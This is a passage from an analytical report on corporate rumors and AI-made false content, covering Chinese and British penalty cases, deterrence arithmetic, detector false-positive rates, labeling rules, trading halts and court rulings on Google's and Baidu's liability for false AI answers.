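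## What the makers and spreaders of rumors have had to pay

Even a successful rebuttal does not stop anyone from starting another rumor. Police, regulators and courts try to deter rumors by penalizing the people who make or spread them. Their records could also help show how much damage rumors do, since a court that awards a firm compensation has to estimate its loss. Most of the cases come from China, where the authorities regularly publicize them.

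### Police cases in China

The cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security (2026) describes each of the 14 cases that the ministry published in August. Nearly all are about carmakers, which the bureau does not name. It says that ten of the 14 men wanted attention and followers, and that the other four were venting their feelings. It does not accuse any of them of trading shares or working for a competitor.

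Just two of the cases involved fake content made with AI. In both, a man made fake videos of car crashes, and one of the two also made fake videos about the head of a company. In three other cases, the false claim was about AI. A man surnamed Wang in Yangzhou and another surnamed Chi in Shanghai each said that a carmaker's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-generated. A third man claimed that a company had used AI videos to blame another firm for accidents involving its own cars.

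The claims about the drifting car show that AI can hurt a firm even without a fake, because it gives people a reason to dismiss genuine footage as AI-generated.

Thirteen of the men received administrative penalties, which Chinese police can impose without a trial. The bureau doesn't specify each man's penalty, but the law it cites allows five to ten days' detention plus a fine of up to 1,000 yuan, about $140. The penalty for minor cases is up to five days' detention or a fine. Police took criminal measures only against Chi. Li (2026), in *今年以来上海警方依法查处网络谣言案件800余起*, reports that a carmaker had complained about false posts from Chi's account on its cars and driver-assistance system.

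The bureau also cites a criminal offense that carries up to seven years in prison, but that offense covers only false reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters and police emergencies, not an invented fall in car sales. That may be why the pair who posted about 700,000 articles are under investigation by Shanghai police for illegal business operations instead, as Internet Info Agency reports.

Several authorities have published totals. Internet Info Agency and CCTV News give Shanghai's figures for rumors about companies, and Li gives the city's figures for rumors of all kinds. CCTV News's *公安部：上半年共侦办利用AI工具生成网络谣言案件170余起* (2026) gives the national figure for AI-made rumors.

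| Police force and period in 2026 | Kind of rumor | Cases | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, to late March | About companies | 50 | 69 |
| Shanghai, to mid-August | About companies | Over 140 | Over 180 |
| Shanghai, to July 22 | All | Over 800 | Over 930 |
| All of China, January to June | Made with AI, on any subject | Over 170 | Over 190 |

Shanghai police handled about four company cases a week both before and after late March, with no sign of an increase during the year. That rate may depend more on how many cases the police have time for than on how many rumors there are. AI cases seem to be a small minority, although police may not always know when someone has used AI. In under seven months, Shanghai police alone handled more than four times as many rumor cases of all kinds as police nationwide handled AI cases in six months.

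None of these totals comes with an estimate of what the firms lost, but an extortion case gives a better hint. The financial website CNFOL reports that, according to Shanghai police, a man surnamed Wang used AI-made rumors to extort 2.3 million yuan from a company. A firm that pays such a sum presumably expects to lose more from the rumors. However, it isn't clear how much the company paid, and a demand shows only what the extortionist hoped to get.

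Some cases end more mildly. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated False Content Leads to Legal Action and Public Apology in China* (2026), Li Auto went to the police about a media company in Jiangxi province that had mass-produced false content with AI, and the media company apologized publicly. Two people who made AI videos of crashes involving Xiaomi cars were detained and fined, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Videos Lead to Legal Action Against Xiaomi Defamers* (2026). Both OECD summaries are AI-generated.

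### Fines for false market news

China's securities regulator can impose much larger fines than the police, but it brings few cases over false market stories. CCTV Finance's *证监会:对余某罚没10亿余元* (2026) reports 19 such cases among the 701 that the regulator handled in 2025, or less than 3 percent, compared with 218 cases of insider trading.

One penalty in August 2026 went to an investor surnamed Sun, who had used AI to write articles from online rumors, according to Securities Times. On November 28, 2023, he posted four nearly identical articles claiming that a broken boiler had stopped a listed company's production of soda ash, a chemical used to make glass. Two days later he posted 13 more, claiming that an earthquake had damaged the factory. Over the same days he made about 85,000 yuan trading soda ash futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the chemical later at a fixed price.

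The regulator's Sichuan office confiscated the profit and fined Sun 400,000 yuan. National Business Daily's *3年前用AI编造“小作文”获利8.5万* (2026) reports that he asked for a lighter penalty on the grounds that he had done little harm, and that the regulator refused.

Sun's argument about the harm may have some merit, since his 17 articles had 8,794 views in total, which is very few for a national futures market. Some or all of his profit may have come from luck. The regulator found that he had disrupted the flow of market information, and it did not need to show that he had moved the price.

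Sun made a profit of nearly 10 yuan per view, roughly 10,000 times as much as the pair in Shanghai, who made about 1 yuan per thousand views. Someone who trades on a rumor can profit without many readers if the price moves the right way.

Two other people, Feng Pengpeng and Ban Keke, ran social media accounts that published a false story about a listed company's chip orders. They earned 119.83 yuan and 173.70 yuan from it, and the Beijing office fined them 200,000 and 250,000 yuan. The fines are so large because China's securities law sets a minimum of 200,000 yuan for false market information, however small the gain. National Business Daily does not say that Feng or Ban used AI.

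In November 2026, the regulator and the police jointly published the most recent batch of cases. Two of the four involved AI, according to Xinhua's *证券监管部门联合公安机关依法处罚编造传播资本市场虚假信息行为* (2026). In the first, an AI app generated a claim that value-added tax on online games would rise from 6 percent to 32 percent. A user surnamed Lu posted it without checking, and a man surnamed Chen passed it on. The regulator penalized both, but the announcement mentions no penalty for the app's provider. In the second, a group used AI to write a story that the regulator was suspending new share listings, and posted it from more than 20 accounts.

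Both AI stories were about government policy and named no firm. Only one of the four cases involved a rumor about a particular company, and it did not involve AI. The rumor's maker had invented a company plan to lay off 30 percent of its staff.

### What courts have awarded to firms

Chinese carmakers have won compensation from several bloggers. The figures in the table come from three 2026 reports by Internet Info Agency: one on Xiaomi and Zunjie, one on BYD's first award, and *Auto Blogger "Long Ge Talks EVs" Sued by Three Carmakers*.

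| Firm | Award in yuan | Who has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 5,000,000 | The account "AutoReport Auto Industry & Economics" |
| BYD | 2,010,000 | A blogger who claimed that a BYD car used 18 liters of fuel per 100 kilometers |
| BYD | 2,000,000 | The blogger "Long Ge Talks EVs" |
| Zunjie | 300,000 | The account "Racing Frappuccino" |
| Seres | 160,000 | "Long Ge Talks EVs" |
| Xpeng | 100,000 | A company linked to "Long Ge Talks EVs" |

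None of the reports mentions AI, so the awards are evidence about false claims in general. The Xiaomi and Zunjie awards and BYD's 2.01 million came from first-instance rulings, which a higher court could change.

The reports also don't explain how the courts arrived at these sums. Under China's unfair competition law, a court that cannot determine the firm's loss or the defendant's gain may choose an amount up to 5 million yuan. Xiaomi received the full 5 million. BYD asked for the same sum in the "Long Ge" case and got 2 million. This suggests, but does not prove, that the courts chose sums within the legal range because nobody had measured the loss.

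If so, the awards are a poor measure of damage. At the invented profit of 10,000 yuan per car used earlier, Xiaomi's 5 million yuan would make up for 500 lost sales, but the number actually lost could be far higher or close to zero. The law also caps what a court can award when it chooses its own figure, so such an award can't fully cover a carmaker's very large loss.

NIO has won four cases as well, according to Internet Info Agency, which gives no amounts. One was against the operator of an account whose unverified rumors about the company drew more than a million reposts. NIO's planned lawsuit over the 700,000 articles could produce the first sizable award for AI-generated rumors, but the two people accused reportedly made only 80,000 yuan from the articles.

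### A fake bid for an oil company

In the clearest British case, Christopher Woolcott, a 44-year-old from London, tried to push up the share price of Touchstone Exploration, an oil and gas company listed in London and Toronto. He bought almost £70,000 worth of its shares between May and November 2024, then invented a private equity firm that wanted to buy the company for £154 million, about twice its market value. Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026) estimates that he could have gained around £70,000 if the news had come out.

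Woolcott forged a letter from the bank HSBC, stating that the bidder had £217 million in its account, and another from a lawyer who did not exist. He told investigators that he had used ChatGPT for "document templates and guidance." He did the rest by older means, downloading logos from Google, making up the signatures and sending the papers by post. ChatGPT may have saved him time, but a patient forger could have found templates elsewhere.

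The plan would probably have failed even with better documents. Touchstone's chief executive, Paul Baay, thought a cash offer at nearly double the share price was too good to be true, and the supposed financier wrote from an AOL address. Baay still agreed to a meeting at a London hotel. Woolcott came under another false name, put on a Boston accent and pressed for a public announcement. He had also joined an online group of Touchstone investors, where he meant to leak the news.

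The company never announced the bid, so the case is evidence of intent but not of any effect on the share price. If investors had believed the bid was real, Touchstone's market value could have risen by about £77 million, more than a thousand times Woolcott's own gain.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its investigation in March 2025. It traced three phone numbers to one handset, and a parking payment showed that Woolcott's car had been near the shop where he posted the documents. The FCA's *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences* reports that he admitted one count of fraud and three of making a false instrument (forging a document) on September 10, 2026. Two months later a court sentenced him to two years in prison, suspended for two years, so he will go to prison only if he breaks the terms in that time, according to the FCA's *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover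 bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026). He must also do 200 hours of unpaid work and pay just over £4,600 in costs, according to *Lät ChatGPT fejka miljardbud* (Colliander, 2026).

US courts have been harsher in two cases that did not depend on AI. Mark Jakob received 44 months in prison for the Emulex hoax. Colliander reports that the property investor Jonathan Larmore got five years for a fake 2023 bid for the office-rental company WeWork, although he made no money from it. Larmore's bid reached the market, which may partly explain why his sentence was much heavier than Woolcott's.

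### When a rumor stops paying

A penalty deters someone who acts for money if the rumor no longer pays on average. Economists usually write the condition like this:

G < p × C

G is the gain the maker expects from a rumor, p is the chance of getting caught, and C is what the maker loses if caught, including any gain the authorities take back. The maker breaks even when p equals G/C. If p is higher, the maker loses more than they gain on average.

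The first three rows of the table use the penalties in the cases above. The last row is for a hypothetical clickbait writer who makes 40,000 yuan, half of what the Shanghai pair earned together, and gets the heaviest administrative penalty. In this scenario, police take back the money, and the writer would pay 1,000 yuan to avoid each day in detention.

| Maker | Gain | Cost if caught | Break-even chance |
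|---|---|---|---|
| Feng, clickbait | 119.83 yuan | 200,120 yuan | 0.06%, or 1 in 1,670 |
| Ban, clickbait | 173.70 yuan | 250,174 yuan | 0.07%, or 1 in 1,440 |
| Sun, trader | 85,000 yuan | 485,000 yuan | 17.5%, or about 1 in 6 |
| Hypothetical clickbait writer, police penalty only | 40,000 yuan | 51,000 yuan | 78%, or about 4 in 5 |

How likely the same kind of writer must be to get caught before false stories stop being profitable depends heavily on who brings the case. The securities regulator's fines for a false story about a listed company's orders are so large compared with the income that even a tiny risk should be enough. For mass-produced articles about cars, ten days in detention and a 1,000 yuan fine are too little unless police catch almost everyone. If police let the writer keep the earnings, the penalty would amount to 11,000 yuan, and the articles would be profitable even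 if the writer were certain to get caught. Only a criminal case would make a much smaller risk enough, about 7 percent if the writer would pay 500,000 yuan to avoid the likely sentence.

Traders are harder to deter because they can bet more. Once a gain reaches 200,000 yuan, Chinese securities law sets the fine at one to ten times the gain. Whatever the size of the bet, a trader then breaks even when the chance of being caught is 50 percent with the lowest fine and 9 percent with the highest. The biggest penalties go to people who trade. GMT8 Press's *CSRC* (2026) describes an influencer surnamed Jin who had to pay more than 83 million yuan for manipulating 32 stocks.

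On the other hand, a trader can't be sure that a rumor will work. Suppose Sun had expected an even chance of making 85,000 yuan or nothing. His expected gain would have been 42,500 yuan, and he would have risked the same 400,000 yuan fine whether or not the rumor worked. His break-even chance of being fined would then fall from 17.5 percent to just under 10 percent.

Nobody knows the chance of getting caught, because nobody counts the rumors whose makers get away with them, but it can be roughly checked. If the 19 cases in 2025 were the only ones caught, fines like Feng's would be enough to deter clickbait as long as people made fewer than about 32,000 false market stories that year. Fines like Sun's would deter traders only if there were fewer than about 110 such stories. The police also catch some people, so the real limits are higher.

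The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) often closes cases without taking enforcement action. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) reports that the SEC filed 456 enforcement actions in the year to September 2025 and closed 1,095 matters without one, so fewer than three in ten outcomes were enforcement actions. These figures are only a loose guide to rumor cases, because they cover every kind of securities case and one investigation can lead to several actions.

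The calculation also assumes that people weigh the gain against the penalty before they act. Feng risked a 200,000 yuan fine for the price of a meal, which makes sense only if Feng did not know about the fine or did not expect to get caught. Sun's penalty came almost three years after his articles, and a punishment that distant may do little to deter someone who wants money this week. The four men in the ministry's cases who were venting their feelings had no financial gain to take away.

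### Why the makers can't pay for the damage

Firms and investors who lose money can sue the person who made the rumor. Securities Times notes that in May 2025 China's supreme court and the securities regulator told courts to support damages claims from people harmed by false market stories. Collecting the money is difficult, though. People who sold Eastroc shares during the four days of falling prices lost very roughly 110 million yuan, which someone earning 80,000 yuan a year would need about 1,400 years to repay, even if they handed over their entire income.

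A firm's loss from a rumor is unrelated to what the rumor's maker earns. A clickbait writer earns the same per view whether the article leads to one canceled order or a thousand, and even a trader like Jakob makes a profit equal to only a small part of the fall in market value.

This also weakens deterrence. A person who has 100,000 yuan can't lose more than that, so a fine of 4 million yuan deters them no more than one of 400,000. If Sun had been able to pay only 100,000 yuan on top of his profit, his break-even chance would have been 46 percent instead of 17.5 percent, and a larger fine would not have changed it.

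When the people who make or spread a rumor can't afford to cover the firm's losses, lawmakers have two options. They can set detention or prison as the penalty, which does nothing to compensate the firm. Or they can make someone richer pay, such as the platform that carried the rumor or the company whose AI system generated it.

### Whether enforcement also punishes honest critics

The most serious objection to this enforcement is that the same laws can silence people with fair complaints. A car owner who describes a real brake failure usually has no laboratory report to prove it. If the company denies the fault and the police take its side, the owner may be detained, and other owners will learn to keep quiet. Buyers then lose a warning, and no estimate of the damage from rumors includes that loss.

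Some of the Chinese cases are concerning. One of the NIO rulings was against a blogger who, in Internet Info Agency's words, "maliciously interpreted" the company's financial reports. Critical analysts also read company accounts pessimistically, and short sellers have uncovered real frauds that way. In two other NIO cases, the complaint was that the accident videos or rumors were unverified, which doesn't mean they were false. BYD won 2.01 million yuan over a fuel consumption figure, though a car's consumption depends a lot on the driver's speed. The courts may have seen good evidence in all of these cases, but the published summaries don't include it.

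The ministry's cases are also hard for outsiders to check, because the notice replaces the companies' names with asterisks. One man wrote that nine out of ten accidents involved one company's products. Taken literally, that is almost certainly false, but many readers would see it as an angry exaggeration.

Campaigns against rumors can also extend to criticism of the government. In December 2025, regulators closed or penalized a batch of accounts for spreading false market information and giving illegal stock tips. According to an AI-generated summary accompanying Caixin's *China Targets AI-Generated Misinformation, Illegal Stock Tips in New Cleanup* (2025), some of these accounts used AI-written articles to criticize regulatory policies and stir up negative feeling among investors. If the summary is accurate, the regulators were objecting at least partly to opinions.

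The authorities reply that they punish people for making up claims, not for criticism. The law the ministry cites applies to people who deliberately spread rumors, and the ministry says all 14 men made up their claims. In the November announcement, the regulator and the police argue that false stories mislead the public and disrupt investors' expectations. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright" Special Campaign* (2026), which began a two-month national campaign, describes its target as "malicious hyping" of information about companies. BYD similarly says it welcomes public oversight but firmly opposes rumors and defamation.

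This answer works well for a fake video of a car crash, because nobody needs to invent a crash to criticize a car, and anyone can check whether it happened. It is much weaker when the dispute is about how to read a company's accounts, or when someone repeats a claim without knowing that it is false. Lu, who posted the AI app's answer about taxes, was careless, but the regulator does not say that Lu meant to deceive anyone. "Malicious hyping" could also cover a true story that someone spreads out of spite.

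No one knows how many of the people punished were honest critics. Police could publish the exact claim, the company's name and the evidence that the claim was false, as the British court hearing did for Woolcott's forged letters. Researchers could then check how many claims in a random sample of cases later turned out to be true.

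## Whether false stories can be caught in time

Fines and court awards come too late to protect a firm from a rumor that is already spreading. Someone has to recognize that the story is false before investors sell or customers leave, which sometimes means within minutes.

### Made with AI, false or spreading

"Detection" can mean finding out whether a video or text is AI-generated, whether a claim is false, or whether a story is spreading about a particular firm. A tool that does one of these may be useless for the others. United Airlines' shares collapsed over a genuine article that had nothing to do with AI. Eastroc said the video about its founder used real footage from a visit in April, so software that looks for synthetic images might have missed it. Google's text about Wolf River was openly an AI answer, but knowing that didn't help readers judge whether it was true.

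Spread is the easiest to detect. Suppose a drinks company normally gets 200 mentions an hour on social media, with a standard deviation of 40. An hour with 500 mentions is 7.5 standard deviations above normal, and the press office should find out why. A popular advertisement could cause the same rise, and the count excludes private conversations, such as the WhatsApp messages about Metro Bank or a customer's chat with an AI system.

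### Detecting AI-made video

Video detectors do well on the fakes they were built for and much worse on new ones. *DF26* (2026) tested two leading detectors on videos from generators missing from their training data. Each detector's score is the percent chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video, so guessing would score 50. The two detectors had scored 94.3 and 92.3 on an older test set, but scored 49.8 and 63.1 on the new one.

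Detectors are also less reliable on clips from social media. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) collected more than 50,000 clips from TikTok, YouTube and other platforms, covering 26 ways of making fakes. Detectors that had scored up to 99.6 percent on laboratory videos did far worse on these. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes an earlier test on fakes that circulated in 2024, in which no commercial detector reached 90 percent accuracy. It also cites a test in which changing a file's quality defeated most open-source detectors. Someone spreading a false rumor can do that in seconds, and platforms often do it by accident when they compress a video.

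### How a financial fake-news detector works

Fazlija, Bakiji and Dauti (2025), in *FinFakeBERT*, trained a detector for written false stories in two stages. They started with BERT, a fairly small language model already trained on a large body of general English text. They then trained it to tell real articles from fake ones, using 239,389 news articles, almost half of them fake. Most of the articles were about politics and other general news. The model correctly classified 98.6 percent of the articles from the same collection that were not used in training.

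In the second stage, the researchers trained the model further on 233 genuine financial articles and 233 fake ones from 16 companies, which they found by going through SEC cases about fraud and false press releases. The best version then wrongly flagged 2.1 percent of genuine Bloomberg articles. Four publicly available detectors flagged between 7.6 and 23.3 percent of the same articles.

The 2.1 percent figure is probably too optimistic for everyday use, because the 233 genuine articles used to train that version also came from Bloomberg, so it had learned Bloomberg's style. A version trained on more recent articles from three news organizations wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of genuine articles. Headlines, which are often what traders see first, were much harder to classify. The best version wrongly flagged 21.7 percent of genuine Bloomberg headlines and 36.8 percent of genuine Reuters headlines.

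It is also unclear how many financial fakes the detector catches. Fazlija and colleagues used all 233 SEC fakes for training and do not report a detection rate for them. The closest figure comes from a related version of the detector, which caught 89.8 percent of the false claims in Fin-Fact, a separate collection of financial claims. But its other scores on that test imply that it also flagged about 46 percent of the true claims. Nobody has shown that one model can catch 90 percent of financial fakes while flagging only 2 percent of genuine stories.

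Some other detectors score even higher. In *The Economic Cost of Financial Fake News in European Capital Markets*, Theodorakopoulos, Theodoropoulou and colleagues (2026) report 0.9999 out of 1 on the measure that *DF26* used for video. They say they selected financial and economic articles from a public collection, but their total of 44,898 is the size of the whole collection, which is mostly about other subjects. Fazlija and colleagues tested four public detectors, two of which had been trained on a collection of the same name. Those two wrongly flagged 7.6 and 23.3 percent of Bloomberg's articles.

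Larger language models have mixed results when they have to judge financial news without looking anything up. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, found that current models struggle to do this. *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task* (2026) reports 96.3 percent accuracy on a contest of this kind, but the model was trained on the contest's own examples and may have learned how its false claims were typically worded. A careful forger can avoid such clues, and a model could not have determined by reading alone whether Emulex's chief executive had really resigned, because someone had to ask the company.

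### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 stories are fake, and a detector catches 90 of them. With a false-positive rate of 2.1 percent, it also flags about 2,100 of the 99,900 genuine stories:

Share of flags that are right = 90 ÷ (90 + 2,098) ≈ 4%

The table applies other false-positive rates from *FinFakeBERT* to the same 100,000 stories. Every row assumes that the detector catches 90 fakes, which is generous for headlines.

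| What the detector reads | False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg articles, best version | 2.1% | 2,098 | 4.1% |
| Bloomberg articles, version trained on recent news | 4.2% | 4,196 | 2.1% |
| Bloomberg headlines, best version | 21.7% | 21,678 | 0.4% |
| Reuters headlines, best version | 36.8% | 36,763 | 0.2% |

The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09 percent, less than a twentieth of the best result, for half the flags to be correct.

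The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to a flagged story. If a news service automatically held each one for 30 minutes, it would delay 23 true stories for every fake, a total of almost 12 hours. Some of those true stories would be warnings that investors needed. Theodorakopoulos and colleagues similarly argue that wrongly suppressing real news can harm a market as much as missing a fake.

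If people check the flags instead, 4 percent may be good enough. If the 100,000 stories were one day's news, checkers would get about 91 flags an hour. At five minutes per flag, they could keep up on average with eight people on duty at all times. But news comes in bursts, and checkers often need more than five minutes to reach a company and get an answer.

### Origin records and watermarks

Software can label a file when creating it, rather than leaving others to look for signs of AI afterward. The label, called an origin record, is attached to the file and states which camera or program made it and what edits followed. A digital signature lets anyone check whether someone has changed the record. The record is lost if someone takes a screenshot or if a platform strips it when processing an upload. Most genuine files also lack a record, so a missing record doesn't prove that a file is fake.

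A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. In one method for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and the language model slightly favors one group. Ordinary text would draw about half its words from that group. If 130 of 200 words come from it, that is 4.2 standard deviations above the expected 100, which is strong evidence of a watermark. In a 20-word text, the same proportion gives 13 words instead of 10, which is only 1.3 standard deviations above and could easily be chance. The one-line jokes that Shen calls lightweight rumors are therefore too short for this method. Rewording a longer text also weakens the watermark, and someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

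Origin records are more useful for showing that something is genuine, which doesn't require the forger's cooperation. If companies digitally signed all their announcements and news services refused unsigned ones, a forger like Mark Jakob would need the company's secret key as well as a convincing press release. A carmaker accused of faking its drifting video could publish the camera's record.

### What the labeling rules require

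China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 1, 2025. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI providers must add a visible label and hidden data that identifies the provider. Platforms must check each upload and mark it as AI-generated if the hidden data confirms this, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says so, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform itself finds traces of AI.

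The rules let a provider leave off the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labeling. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months, which could help police find a rumor's maker but doesn't warn viewers. The rules also forbid people to remove labels maliciously, but this ban was already in force when a man cropped the label off the noodle delivery video.

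Chinese authorities enforce the labeling rules. In the first major action, they ordered platforms to remove over 13,000 accounts and 543,000 unlabeled items, according to Yonnex Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026). In April 2026 they penalized CapCut, Cat Box and Instant Dream AI, according to GMT8 Press's *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026). It is hard to tell how much unlabeled content remains. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that China produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, so even a small unlabeled share would amount to millions of clips.

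The EU's newer rules began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Providers of AI systems must mark their output in a machine-readable form. People and companies that use AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, including consumer safety and finance. The text needs no label if a person has properly reviewed it or has editorial control over it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

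The Commission explains that the EU's labeling duty does not cover a private person who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media, unless they regularly earn money that way. An angry customer would therefore not have to label a fake, though a clickbait business would. The AI provider must add a machine-readable mark in both cases, but iFeng Tech's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) notes that common technical standards for the marks were still unfinished when the December deadline passed.

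Labels on AI-generated content work best when the person sharing it is careless, or when it is satire that others might mistake for news. A person who wants to deceive has good reason to remove them. In March 2026 Indicator's *AI labels* reported multiple gaps in labeling after an audit of three AI generators and five social media platforms. Labels could also help a forger if viewers come to assume that anything without one is real.

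### What a trading halt can do

An exchange can halt trading in a share without knowing whether a story about the company is true. Nasdaq, like other US exchanges, sets limits for each share around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the limits are 5 percent above and below that average. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Nasdaq can also impose longer halts, like those that ended the falls in Emulex and United.

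The automatic pauses did not exist at the time of the Emulex hoax. If trading had paused for five minutes after each 5 percent drop, the stock would have gone through about 17 pauses, totaling at least 85 minutes, before hitting the low it reached in 16 minutes. The company would have had time to deny the story, and fewer people would have sold at the bottom.

Trading halts do little against a slow fall in a share price. Eastroc's shares lost about 2 percent a day, which would not have triggered a pause on Nasdaq. The hoaxes about explosions would not have stopped trading across the whole US market either, because that requires the S&P 500 to fall 7 percent in a day.

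Halts also have drawbacks. Most sharp falls follow genuine news, and a halt then prevents people from selling for good reasons. A halt may also increase volatility after trading resumes. In 1994 the finance researchers Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin compared halts on the New York Stock Exchange with similar moments when trading continued. On the first full day after a halt, trading volume was 230 percent higher than after those moments, and volatility was 50 to 115 percent higher. The halts may have followed more dramatic news than the comparison could account for. The study also did not look separately at false stories, for which a halt might work better because the story can be disproved before trading resumes.

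### What would shorten the delay

A trading halt is the most useful of these measures against a forged announcement about a listed company, because it delays the damage while the company responds. Investors lose a few minutes of trading whenever genuine news moves a price enough to trigger a halt. Signed announcements could stop some forgeries before publication while delaying true news almost not at all, but they don't stop rumors from other sources.

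When a rumor spreads over days, it makes sense for a firm to check only the stories about it that are spreading unusually fast. Suppose 5 percent of these are false, a figure invented for illustration. Of 1,000 such stories, a detector that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 2.1 percent of true stories would flag 45 fakes and 20 true stories, so about 69 percent of its flags would be right. Waiting for a story to spread means accepting some damage, but no true story has to be held back, and a firm in Eastroc's position would still have had days to find the original footage.

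Earlier detection helps only if someone can then correct the story. A firm that regularly asks the main AI systems about itself may find a false answer before its customers do. But Wolf River's customers were still canceling contracts six months after its staff found Google's false text.

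## Whether platforms and AI providers should be liable

The people who start rumors can rarely pay for the damage, so a firm that wants compensation has to look for someone richer. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, but only if it can pay for the harm.

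The American judge Learned Hand wrote a similar test for carelessness as a formula in 1947:

B < P × L

Someone is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm without it multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose 10 percent of an AI system's accusations against firms are false, and each false one costs the firm $20 in profit. A check that catches every error is then worth making if it costs less than $2 per accusation. A check that catches only half of them is worth making if it costs less than $1.

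### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

A large platform can pay damages and can take down a video in minutes, but it usually doesn't know whether the video is true. Nobody at the platforms that carried the Eastroc video could have known what was said at a motorcycle company in April, and software that looks for fakes raises too many false alarms to settle the question. The platform can act with little effort only after someone sends it proof. But it can spot some kinds of abuse without judging the truth, such as 4,000 accounts run from five computers.

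An AI provider's ability to prevent harm depends on how its system is used. When Christopher Woolcott asked ChatGPT for document templates, OpenAI had little chance of telling a forger's request from an honest one. A search company that publishes an AI answer about a firm has both the answer and its source pages, and can compare them before anyone else sees the text. For this kind of rumor, the provider can clearly prevent the harm at lower cost than anyone else.

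The target firm's insurer can pay claims but can't stop a rumor. It can also encourage firms to prepare, for example by charging lower premiums to those that regularly check AI systems' answers about them. In December 2025 the cyber-insurance company Coalition began offering cover for deepfakes that harm a firm's reputation. The cover pays for forensic analysis, legal help to get the deepfakes removed, and crisis communications. An insurer can check those bills far more easily than a claim for lost sales.

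Insurance alone gives no one but the target firm a reason to be careful, because that firm pays the premiums. An insurer can often sue whoever caused a loss it has covered, but only if the law makes that party liable.

### Google and the two publishers

In January 2026 Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, gave false answers about the German bookseller Verlagshaus24 to people who searched for its name and the German word for "scam," which Google's autocomplete had suggested. One answer began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, name changes and unanswered letters. It relied on a law firm's warning about other companies.

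The complaint moved slowly in the case decided by Munich Regional Court I (2026). The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not handle complaints at that email address and directed them to an online form, which they used. A search on February 10 still produced a similar answer. On February 24, Google asked for more information. The text had changed by the time the court ruled on May 28, 115 days after the first letter.

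The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It treated the overview as Google's own statement, mainly because the AI had organized and evaluated the material in its own words and had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if readers could check it, and that the overview gave no sign of being unreliable. Google also pointed to real complaints from customers. The court found that anonymous reviews did not prove the claims, and that none described people subscribing unknowingly.

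In Germany, an ordinary search engine has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The court declined to extend this protection to AI Overviews because Google can compare its text with the sources. It also reasoned that no one would be liable if Google were not, since the publishers could not sue the linked websites over a claim those websites had never made.

The decision is narrower than some headlines suggested. It is an interim injunction, so the publishers did not have to prove that Google was at fault, and they did not ask for damages. The court also left open whether a provider must check a statement before anyone complains, because Google had received a complaint.

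*Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reports that Google plans to appeal and that the case will go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The claim about the Federal Court of Justice is probably wrong, because appeals against interim injunctions end at the higher regional court. The press had reported no appeal ruling by early December 2026.

A few days later, a Berlin court took a different view of AI Overviews. According to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*, a perfume company had objected to AI answers that named its brands alongside cheaper imitations. The court ruled that the search engine was only gathering information from other websites and had no "decisive influence" over the answers. But this was a trademark and competition case, and the AI seems to have summarized its sources fairly accurately, so a court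 could agree with the ruling and still hold Google liable for a claim its AI invented.

### Baidu and the lawyer

The leading Chinese case involves a person rather than a firm. In September 2024 the Nanjing lawyer Li Xiaoliang found that the search company Baidu was suggesting searches that linked him to crimes. Red Star News reports that he sent Baidu a legal letter on September 27. Three days later, Baidu's AI answered a question about his prison sentence with "three years," next to a photo of him in his lawyer's robe. Another man with the same name had received that sentence for causing an explosion.

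Baidu argued that it could not have foreseen the error and that the law should protect neutral technology. A district court in Nanjing found Baidu at fault because its AI had combined the text and the photo into a new false statement. The court did not hold Baidu liable for the suggested searches. The city's intermediate court upheld the decision.

Li asked for 150,000 yuan for lost working time, damages for distress, and an apology displayed on Baidu's home page for eight months. He got a written apology. According to Legal Daily, the court refused to award money because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had taken steps to fix the problem. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) notes that the court did not impose strict liability, under which a provider pays for harm even if it was not at fault.

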